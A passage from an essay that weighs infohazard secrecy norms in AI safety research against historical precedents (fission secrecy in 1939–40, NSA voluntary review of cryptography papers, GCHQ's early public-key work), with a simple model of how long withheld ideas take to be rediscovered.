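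Smyth gives a different reason for Joliot's refusal in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project. He writes that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter in the *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart is more convincing here, because he had access to Joliot's papers, could question Kowarski, and prints the cable in which the French blame the news service. On either account, Joliot thought the Americans were already publishing.

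Pegram then let the Columbia papers go ahead. According to Szilard, this decision also rested on a mistake. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and pledged him to secrecy, so Goldhaber's knowledge was not evidence of a leak.

On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons on average, a number known as ν. At that value, only a quarter to a third of the neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction, so a chain reaction looked easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed. The estimate alarmed people, but it wasn't strictly an information hazard in Bostrom's sense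 because it was false, and his definition covers only true information.

### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States continued. Szilard tried to interest Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's new committee on uranium, in some form of secrecy. He even proposed extra pay for young physicists, who would give up a lot by not publishing before they had made a name. Briggs's committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who sat in on one of its meetings suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

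A few physicists had already withheld work voluntarily. Szilard held back a long paper on building a nuclear reactor with graphite. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, withdrew a doctoral thesis that was already in proof, and Fermi, at Pegram's request, kept quiet about a measurement of graphite. Szilard was also bargaining. He planned to tell the government that he would publish the reactor paper unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium. Einstein wrote a letter that helped get the message to President Roosevelt.

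This piecemeal approach offered no protection when authors didn't know what their results could be used for. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported a new element, neptunium, that forms when neutrons strike uranium. Neptunium was the first step towards plutonium, which is well suited to bombs. Louis Turner at Princeton had realised this and agreed to delay his own paper, but McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested.

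Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journals to screen papers on fission. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he used his position on its research council to propose a committee on publications. He then wrote to the editors of scientific journals. Editors who were unsure whether to publish a paper on fission sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small subcommittee and reported back with a decision. The subcommittee let some papers through as harmless and held back the rest. Physicists whose papers were held back could expect to see them printed one day with the original date and some acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, by Weart's account, the subcommittee had imposed total censorship on American fission research.

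Weart says that physicists did this with no government participation, which is slightly too strong. Smyth lists Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, among the subcommittee's members, though Smyth agrees that the arrangement was purely voluntary. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. If Smyth is right, neither Germany's invasion of France in May nor the neptunium letter can have prompted the proposal, though both must have made editors easier to convince.

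### Why it held the second time

Breit had several advantages: there were few journals, everyone feared the same enemy, the physicists agreed on what to withhold, authors kept their credit, and a government was ready to take over. Some of these explain less of his success than they seem to.

Szilard had the main journal's support in 1939 because its editor, Tate, had already joined. His plan also protected credit through dated submissions, as Breit's did. Both features were probably necessary, but Szilard's pact collapsed despite having them, so they can't explain why Breit's plan succeeded in 1940.

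The German threat was a more important reason for secrecy. In early 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all knew how dangerous Hitler was, but they expected a bomb to take many years, if it was possible at all. By June 1940 the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The United States didn't enter the war for another eighteen months, so fear was enough to win support for secrecy before the country was fighting. The war also led Joliot's team in Paris, which had held out against secrecy, to stop publishing in September 1939, so Americans who kept quiet in 1940 no longer had to worry that the team would publish first.

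Having an enemy isn't enough to make voluntary secrecy work, however. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, notes that the US government also ran a voluntary press censorship scheme in the First World War. It largely failed because the information appeared in publications that hadn't joined. A scheme that began in 1941 got good compliance by using a narrow code that identified types of military information useful to the enemy.

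Breit's physicists agreed on a topic, uranium fission, and on who would decide doubtful cases. This agreement was less exact than a code, but it was more useful than a shared view of the danger, which they had lacked in 1939 and didn't entirely need. Bohr, for example, thought the danger was small but was still willing to cooperate.

The government's readiness to take over better explains why the secrecy lasted than why it began. In April 1940 officials had left the matter to the scientists. That June Roosevelt put the uranium committee under a new defence research organisation, and contracts followed in the autumn. Breit's arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but by then it handled hardly any papers, because most of the physicists who might have submitted them were doing war work.

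The usual list of differences omits the standing of the person asking. Weart thinks the French might have found the 1939 plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Breit could write to editors from inside the National Academy of Sciences, while Szilard had no job and a reputation for pestering people, though he understood the problem better than almost anyone he wrote to. A small group that asks others to keep quiet would do well to remember that scientists respond to the standing of the person asking as well as to the argument.

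### The Meyer letter and the study group

Cryptography had no Szilard. The pressure for secrecy came from the government, and the researchers mostly resisted it.

In the mid-1970s academics at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. Several of them planned to present papers at a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Before the symposium, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the institute that the talks might break arms export law, since foreigners would be present and the rules covered technical data about codes. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency denied responsibility for the letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own.

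The letter frightened people anyway. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his defense, as it would for a professor's, so his adviser presented the paper instead. The MIT group stopped sending out copies of its work until lawyers had reviewed the matter. The symposium went ahead and nobody was prosecuted. The following year, the Justice Department concluded in a nonbinding memo that using the export rules to restrain privately developed cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

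This left Inman, the NSA's director, in a weak position, and he complained about it in public. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, quotes a 1979 speech in which he said that some people worried that the government had too much power over private cryptology, but "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little". He feared that foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. He also thought American codes were at risk, because some of the equipment dated from soon after the Second World War and the agency expected new designs to stay in service until 2030. He made clear that he would ask for new legal powers if nobody found another solution.

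At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes its nine members as mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, some university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. None sought a security clearance for the work, so they couldn't examine the secret evidence for the NSA's fears. They accepted as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed, but rejected a compulsory system, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary.

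Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* presented the group's mild 1981 recommendations to computer scientists. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would say which research areas interested it. Authors in those areas could send it a manuscript when they submitted the paper to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after the committee's review.

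One member, Davida, voted against this. The NSA had briefly put his cipher device under a secrecy order. He argued that nobody could draw a clear line between basic research and knowledge useful for actual code systems. He also feared, reasonably given Inman's speech, that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed.

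### What became of voluntary review

Accounts of how voluntary review turned out conflict. Pierce said in 1984 that it had failed. He quoted a 1982 book on the NSA that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" the review, and reported that the agency was threatening to enforce restrictive laws instead. In *Codes, Keys, and Conflicts* (ACM, 1994), a panel of the main American society of computer scientists concluded the opposite. The review was still running fourteen years after it began. The NSA had asked for few changes, some authors had chosen not to publish at its request, and the panel saw no long-term chilling effect on research.

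The early numbers support the ACM panel's account. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year, so many researchers must have been taking part. The agency thought two of the papers had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also reports that the review was still in effect and had done no lasting harm, but it cites the ACM panel for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

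Researchers gave up little by taking part. MIT routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to other experts for comment at the same time, so by the time the agency had read a paper, plenty of other people had too. The NSA knew that this was more a courtesy than a secrecy system. Its main worry was that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through. We can't tell from the 46 papers whether researchers would have kept quiet about such a discovery.

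In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel examined how much secrecy science should accept for the sake of security. According to the National Research Council's summary of its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. It recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information. The government had been moving toward more control. When the National Science Foundation funded Adleman in December 1980, it required him to report any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to sixty days while officials decided.

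In an appendix to the same report, Wallerstein was wary of copying the cryptographers' scheme in other fields, because he thought they were unlike cryptography. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA understood the subject and used it every day, and few papers caused the agency trouble.

### AI safety without a Breit

Breit's committee shows that reputable scientists can keep an important secret without a law requiring it. The defender's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the lack of a statute discredits infohazard norms. It does less to support the norms themselves, because the voluntary schemes had other features that AI safety lacks.

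Most obviously, voluntary secrecy is easier when few people have to agree. In early 1939 only two groups in the world, at Columbia and in Paris, were running the decisive neutron experiment, and one refusal was enough to defeat the pact. The AI safety community is already larger than that, and it is a small part of the relevant field. The big machine-learning conferences receive tens of thousands of papers a year, mostly from people who have never agreed to any infohazard norm and may never have heard of one. Breit's censorship, by contrast, also covered physicists who were not already worried about bombs.

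A defender can answer that the norm doesn't have to silence everyone. If a safety researcher has an idea that nobody else is close to, withholding it delays others, as Szilard hoped withholding his reactor paper would. This is a fair answer, but it accepts delay instead of containment. Judging what the delay is worth means guessing how soon others will have the idea, and physicists in 1939 guessed badly. Szilard underestimated how quickly the French would publish, while Fermi and the French each overestimated how many laboratories were working on the neutron question.

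Control over publication has mostly disappeared as well. Breit needed a few editors to cooperate, and papers took long enough to reach print that someone could stop them. A researcher can now post a new training method on a public website immediately, and a moderator who later removed it would risk drawing more attention to it (the Streisand effect).

AI safety researchers could easily protect credit for work they withhold. Szilard's plan used the date a journal received a paper. Today a researcher can run a file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the contents, and post the string publicly. Anyone can later check that the released file matches it. This wouldn't help a young researcher who needs a publication now, so Szilard's suggestion of extra pay is still worth considering.

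Physicists also disagreed about the danger, so disagreement among AI researchers distinguishes the two cases less than critics suppose. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible, yet both were willing to hold papers back for the sake of colleagues who were more worried. Ruthenis similarly urges AI researchers not to share information that would be dangerous if other people's models of the risk were right. But the physicists agreed on which facts would settle the question. They knew that the number of neutrons per fission mattered, knew roughly how large it had to be, and could measure it by experiment. Researchers who worry about AI have no comparable number or experiment to settle their disagreements.

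That makes it more important to have somebody outside the project who can decide. Breit's subcommittee drew its members from several institutions, and a cryptographer who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a panel on which the agency's appointees were a minority. AI safety researchers have no comparable body to send a paper to. The closest equivalent, Conjecture's panel of outsiders, would judge only the company's own projects.

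Help from a government would solve some of this, but Szilard, who had done the most to start nuclear secrecy, had no say in what it became. In the spring of 1940 Briggs at first wanted to leave him and Fermi out of a meeting on uranium because the subject was secret. In June Briggs dissolved an advisory group that included them because he feared Congress would object to spending money on the advice of recent immigrants. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted a letter in 1942 proposing to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, and kept him under surveillance even after security officials recommended stopping.

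Breit's strict censorship was needed for only a year or two before war work absorbed the people it covered. The cryptographers' review lasted much longer but called for withholding very little. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would withhold most of its results for as long as it saw fit, with no war to unite its field and no government about to take over. Neither the physicists nor the cryptographers tried to keep that much secret voluntarily for that long.

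## Ideas compared with fissile material and code

The Manhattan Project mostly guarded things that were too big to steal. It spent about four-fifths of its money on plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, Washington, which made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs.

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as knowledge, though the born-secret doctrine gets most of the attention. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, gave its agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, after its engineers had spent much of the intervening time finding uranium, building a reactor and extracting plutonium. Thirty years later, The Progressive printed Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, but a reader who understood all of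 it would still have needed a working fission bomb to set off the weapon.

Cryptographers guard keys, algorithms and software. A key is the string of characters that sets up a cipher for particular users, who can replace it quickly if they learn that a spy has it. Careful designers assume that the enemy has a copy of the cipher machine, so that only the key has to stay secret. An algorithm is harder to replace, because engineers may have built it into thousands of devices. Secret software can be copied by anyone who gets hold of it. Cryptographers occasionally try to keep a mathematical idea secret too. They can't undo a leak by changing the idea, because opponents who have understood it will keep that knowledge.

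AI safety norms mostly cover ideas, though some also cover code. Conjecture can restrict access to a folder of code, but a researcher can pass on a promising research direction in one sentence, and the listener can't unlearn it. Cryptographers' ideas are therefore a closer precedent for these norms than plutonium is. The British government kept one such idea secret for nearly twenty-eight years, and the dates are known well enough to measure how long the rest of the world took to discover it.

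### A simple model of rediscovery

Withholding an idea delays other people only until one of them thinks of it. Suppose that N other groups might find the idea, and that each finds it at an average rate of r times a year. If r is 0.1, one group working alone would take ten years on average. Together the groups find the idea at a rate of N × r, so the expected wait for the first of them is:

expected delay = 1 / (N × r)

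For two groups at a rate r of 0.1 per year, the delay is 5 years. For a hundred groups at the same rate, it is about five weeks. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured r for ideas about AI, and it must vary enormously from one idea to another.

The formula assumes that the groups work independently, that their chances stay the same from year to year, that the group withholding the idea never leaks it, and that whoever finds it next publishes or uses it at once. Even if all of this holds, 5 years is an average, and there is a 50% chance that one of the two groups finds the idea within 3.5 years.

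The delay depends heavily on what we assume the next finder does. If some of the hundred groups would also keep quiet and leave the idea unused, only the others count towards N. Persuading fifty groups to do so extends the delay from five weeks to ten, persuading ninety extends it to a year, and persuading ninety-nine extends it to ten years. Nearly all the benefit comes from persuading the last few groups, which helps to explain why Breit's committee could achieve so much and why Joliot's refusal was so damaging.

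The model can also include leaks. If the group withholding an idea leaks it at a rate of 0.2 a year, the expected delay with two other groups falls from 5 years to 2.5. With a hundred other groups, the delay hardly changes, because one of them would find the idea within weeks anyway. Conjecture's access lists are therefore worth the trouble only for ideas that few outsiders are close to finding.

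Once an idea is available, a group still has to build the dangerous thing. Let B be the build time. The table gives the total time before another group has the dangerous thing, again with r at 0.1.

| | B = 3 years | B near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Idea published | 3 years | almost none |
| Idea withheld, 2 other groups | 8 years | 5 years |
| Idea withheld, 100 other groups | 3 years and 5 weeks | 5 weeks |

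Withholding adds the same delay in both columns, but a failure of secrecy is much worse in the right-hand one. If a bomb takes three years to build, a government that discovers a leak has three years to watch for reactors, negotiate or prepare. If B is near zero, the secret was the only obstacle. People who cite the bomb as a success for secrecy may therefore be crediting secrecy with delays that came from B.

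B also depends on who has the idea. A rival can start building before it has every idea it needs, as the Manhattan Project did when it began the Hanford plant without a workable design for a plutonium bomb. A large AI company has already bought its chips for other purposes, so B for a new training method may be little more than the time the company needs to test it and train a model, while a student with a laptop might never be able to train the model.

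### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts other countries' communications and protects the British government's own. To exchange coded messages in the 1960s, two people first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to carry from one to the other. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and American officials shipping keys by the ton.

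James Ellis joined GCHQ's communications security branch in 1965. He wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces found the amount of key material troublesome, but everyone, including him, thought it unavoidable. It seemed obvious that if the recipient knew nothing that an eavesdropper didn't also know, either both could read the message or neither could.

Ellis changed his mind after reading an October 1944 Bell Telephone report by an author he couldn't identify. It proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line, to drown out the speaker for anyone listening in, and then subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but the recipient needed no shared secret because he took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and he proved within a few minutes that they could.

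His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables. Everyone may own copies, including the eavesdropper.

1. The recipient picks a random number, k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x together with the message, p, in the second table and sends back the result, z.
3. The recipient looks up z together with k in the third table, which gives p.

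An eavesdropper sees x and z but needs k. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k.

Ellis had shown that public-key encryption was possible, but no one could build tables as large as his method required, and by his own account he knew too little number theory to find a substitute. The problem remained unsolved at GCHQ for nearly four years. Then Clifford Cocks, who had joined in 1973 with a mathematics degree from Cambridge, heard about it and, according to Singh, solved it in less than an hour. Cocks dated his paper 20 November 1973.

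In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and reveals only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can reverse this, but finding such large primes from N is extremely hard. With the small primes 3 and 5, for example, N is 15. The message 7 becomes 13, the remainder when 7¹⁵ is divided by 15. The recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, then divides 13 itself by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7, the original message.

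Malcolm Williamson, another Cambridge graduate, also took less than an hour to find a method. Two months after Cocks, Williamson (1974) set out a scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it. The recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back. The sender then removes the first padlock and posts the box again, and the recipient opens it, so neither has to send a key. Williamson later thought of a simpler method, in which two people start from a number that everyone knows. Each raises it to a secret power and sends the other the remainder on division by a large, known number. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power. Both end up with the same number, which they can use as a key. He did not write this up until 10 August 1976.

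By then academics were close behind. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented Ellis's general idea at a conference in New York, but they had no working method. Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the pair had little idea how to find one, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the NSA. The next month they found one that was almost exactly Williamson's key exchange, and they published it in November. An NSA official had already filed a memo on 15 October concluding that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the idea, was no longer a secret. On 4 April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials.

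GCHQ said nothing for another twenty years. In 1982 Diffie, who had heard rumours, persuaded Ellis to meet him in Cheltenham. In a pub there, Diffie asked how Ellis had come to invent public-key cryptography. "That is what you did," Ellis replied. By then anyone could read about the idea in a library, so Ellis was protecting only the fact that GCHQ had invented it first.

In his 1987 history, Ellis explained that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only for historical accuracy, and only after clearly demonstrating that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Under this practice, as under MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy, people have to justify disclosure but not secrecy. According to Singh, GCHQ was about to go public in 1987 but grew cautious when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published embarrassing memoirs.

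GCHQ put the papers on the web on 16 December 1997, and Cocks announced the story at a conference two days later. Ellis had died on 25 November. Campbell reports in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that historians complained that the agency had released only retyped versions and would not show anyone the originals, although Diffie accepted that the agency's claim was probably right. In March 2016, the agency released Ellis's 1970 paper and a companion paper on analogue encryption, according to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016).

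### What the delays measure

The dates below come from Ellis's own list of references.

| Result | At GCHQ | In the open | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret, as an idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Williamson's key exchange | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last delay is a minimum, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it down. Ellis, who was there, attributes the key exchange to Williamson's 1976 paper. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, and some others instead treat Williamson's 1974 paper as the forerunner of Diffie and Hellman's method, which would make the delay nearly three years.

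A single delay of six years and five months is limited evidence that secrecy works. Under the model's assumptions, it is compatible with an expected delay of anything from under two years to about 250 years. The case also wasn't randomly selected. GCHQ felt able to disclose the work because other people had found the idea, and historians can't count any ideas that agencies still keep secret and nobody has rediscovered.

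The dates also conflict with the assumption of a constant rate. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman produced a working method ten months after Diffie and Hellman presented the idea without one, and Cocks and Williamson each found one in under an hour. For six years GCHQ was mainly keeping secret the question of whether people could communicate securely without first sharing a key, which able mathematicians answered quickly once they heard it. AI safety researchers who worry more about concepts than about code can reasonably cite this in their favour.

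But GCHQ's secrecy seems to have slowed GCHQ as well. It took nearly four years to get from the idea to a method, while the academics found one method in about two months and another in about ten. Perhaps Cocks could have found a method in 1970 if anybody had been allowed to tell him the idea. GCHQ didn't exploit what it had, either. Campbell reports that American engineers who designed equipment for verifying arms control treaties first learned of digital signatures, a way of proving who sent a message, from *Scientific American*. By 1986 they had put RSA in monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site.

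Schneier thinks the British had the mathematics but didn't grasp its significance, because soldiers already have a chain of command to carry their keys. This is too harsh on Ellis, who says he started from the armed forces' trouble with keys. His criticism is fairer about digital signatures, which GCHQ seems to have missed and which became very important to commerce.

The NSA thought it had lost something. In 1979 one of its mathematicians, Robert Kibler, shared Inman's worry about better codes and warned that outsiders would keep discovering ideas the agency had thought were its own. Bomgardner concludes that the agency coped, but outsiders cannot check how many messages it could no longer read.

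### Computing power and uranium

Advanced chips play a role in AI similar to uranium's in nuclear weapons. Training a large model takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them, so having an idea for a better model isn't enough to build one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling chips much as governments control fissile material. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who make the case for this in detail, also concede its limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to releasing a trained model's weights (the learned numbers, which are all anyone with suitable machines needs to run it).

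That second concession is a large one. Computing power lengthens B for someone who has to train a model from scratch, but weights, unlike plutonium, can be downloaded, and a person who downloads them can skip the training. Companies therefore have good reason to guard weights, but weights are closer to secret software than to the research ideas that infohazard norms mostly cover.

Chips also differ from uranium because ideas can make them less scarce. If a researcher finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, many more people can afford to train it. The nuclear counterpart would be a cheaper way to enrich uranium, and that possibility is a good reason for a government to classify enrichment research. Ideas for more efficient training are among the most likely infohazards, since Conjecture's list begins with faster training. A defender of withholding can say that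 chip controls will not work for long if researchers keep publishing ways to train models with fewer chips, which seems right.

Recent critics of the nuclear analogy emphasise the differences. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that a nuclear power station can run without the steps that make material for a bomb, so inspectors can watch for those steps. They see no equivalent in AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They also note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They would rather have countries agree on how to behave than try to restrict access to the technology. That may be good advice for countries, but a small research group can't sign a treaty, and what it publishes is one of the few things it controls.

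In War on the Rocks, Gibbons (September 2026) quotes two other critics who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. She does find the comparison useful for one purpose, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model. A researcher with a forum account has similar freedom to publish, though the decision usually matters far less.

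Hatz argues that the analogy needn't be close to be useful, since finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. As one example, she cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas, leaving its rivals close behind. A nonprofit is unlikely to have better security than Los Alamos, though it may attract fewer spies.

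### Ideas that nobody has tested

An idea can be true and important without appearing so. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) wrote that he was in "an embarrassing position" because he had come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption. He had no proof that his method was secure. Campbell adds that Williamson wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, and that an academic could have asked anyone in the world. Methods built on the theory he doubted, including the key exchange he described in the same paper, now protect much of the world's internet traffic.

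AI researchers have a harder time judging an idea before testing it. Many plausible ideas for improving a neural network fail when tested, and others work on small models but not large ones. A researcher who withholds an untested idea doesn't know whether it is an infohazard in Bostrom's sense, because his definition covers only true information and the idea may be false.

Uncertainty can support either policy. A cautious person can argue that an author who can't tell whether an idea is dangerous should keep quiet. But readers can't tell either. They would have to pick the idea out from thousands of others and spend money testing it, so B is rarely zero, even for a company with plenty of chips. A warning may help them, because an author who announces that one idea is too dangerous to discuss has told them where to look. It is often safer to leave a dull-looking idea unpublished, or even to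 publish it in an obscure paper, than to hint publicly that it is dangerous.

### When publication helps defenders

The rediscovery model counts only the harm that withholding research delays, but published research can also help people protect themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for weighing that benefit against the harm. The paper appeared after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Several critics of the delay cited computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws so that somebody will fix them.

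Shevlane and Dafoe begin with how much attackers gain from publication. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. They gain the most if they can use the idea but not discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". In the model, these attackers have a low r and a short B. For a new training method, one might be a well-funded company some way behind the leaders, with the chips and the engineers but not the best researchers.

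Defenders gain from publication if they wouldn't otherwise have known about the problem, if enough people will work on it, and if a solution exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws meet most of these conditions well. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Flaws in locks meet them less well. Locksmiths called a computer security researcher irresponsible when he published, in 2003, a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time.

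The case for open publication is weakest in nuclear engineering, where research can help attackers without helping defenders. If somebody had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have found it easier to destroy each other's cities but no easier to protect their own, because centrifuge plans don't help anyone build a bunker. This is a much better argument for nuclear secrecy than the danger of bombs alone.

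AI falls somewhere in between. Shevlane and Dafoe think its misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

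This supports caution, but it isn't quite an argument for infohazard norms. The framework mainly concerns people who mean to do harm. AI safety researchers more often fear a company that builds something dangerous while trying to build something useful, in which case attackers and defenders may work in the same office. An appendix extends the framework to accidents, where the question is whether publication makes careless use more likely. The framework also leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, as the paper states.

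Shevlane and Dafoe give advice that many researchers will find uncomfortable. People often justify publishing an idea by saying that somebody else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this consideration aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The advice makes sense if the field might listen, because a norm that nearly everyone follows can delay an idea for years. But if ninety of a hundred groups have never heard of the norm, a researcher who follows it still delays the idea by only about six weeks.

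### The case for publishing almost nothing

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, goes much further. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.) Leake argues that almost all AI research is potentially exfohazardous and that researchers should share it only in private, with people they trust. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to make AI powerful than to align it. Nearly any insight is useful to both groups, so publishing it mostly helps the larger one. Leake cares about which group succeeds first, and so argues that a researcher should ask whether an idea helps alignment *more* than capabilities, and that the answer is almost always no.

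Leake replies to the usual objections. An idea that is already public can still gain attention, a small push in the wrong direction still moves things the wrong way, and calling an idea frightening tells people that it is powerful. Leake admits that there is no suitable place to share research privately, and suggests keeping it to oneself, or playing a video game if that is too hard. Leake accepts that alignment would be harder without open publication, but thinks it would still be possible.

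The argument is more consistent than most discussions, and its point about attention is good. But the imbalance in numbers can also be a reason to share an idea. Suppose a hundred capabilities groups and two alignment groups could each find the idea, at an illustrative rate of 0.1 a year. If its discoverer keeps quiet, the first capabilities group finds it after about five weeks on average. If that group is a company that treats the idea as a trade secret, the alignment groups have to find it for themselves, which takes five years on average, or about fifty times as long.

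Leake could answer that alignment researchers are better at finding such ideas and need less outside help. Leake suggests something like this, arguing that people who see the danger probably reason better in general, but offers no evidence. To make up for being outnumbered fifty to one, each alignment group would have to find ideas fifty times as fast. The calculation doesn't apply to ideas that are useless for alignment, because alignment researchers don't need them, so following Leake's advice there sacrifices very little. It applies fully to research on how trained networks work inside, which Leake also wants researchers to stop publishing.

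## What hindsight has vindicated

People who cite Szilard in defence of secrecy usually mean that events proved him right. Hindsight vindication is later evidence that the people who kept a secret were right that it was real, that it was dangerous, or that keeping it helped. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

An organization can show that a secret was real by releasing dated records that outsiders can check, as GCHQ tried to do in 1997. To show that the secret was dangerous, it needs an outcome that outsiders can observe, such as an explosion or a broken cipher. Whether secrecy helped depends on what would have happened if the organization had published. Nobody can observe that, so historians have to estimate it from what other people knew, what they lacked and how close they were to the same result.

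The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the secret about nuclear fission was real and dangerous, and within a week the US government published Smyth's account of how the project had worked. But neither the bombing nor the account shows that the physicists' silence in 1940 slowed anybody down. The best evidence that it did concerns graphite.

### Fermi's carbon and Bothe's graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium. In 1940 the practical choices were graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen in place of the ordinary kind. Industry made graphite by the ton, but heavy water was very scarce.

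That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Fermi kept the result quiet at Pegram's request, after losing his temper when Szilard suggested doing so. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured carbon's absorption in Heidelberg and concluded that it was too high for carbon to be useful. The German programme settled on heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it could have led the Germans to take a different approach. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, also treats Bothe's result as an error with "profound consequences".

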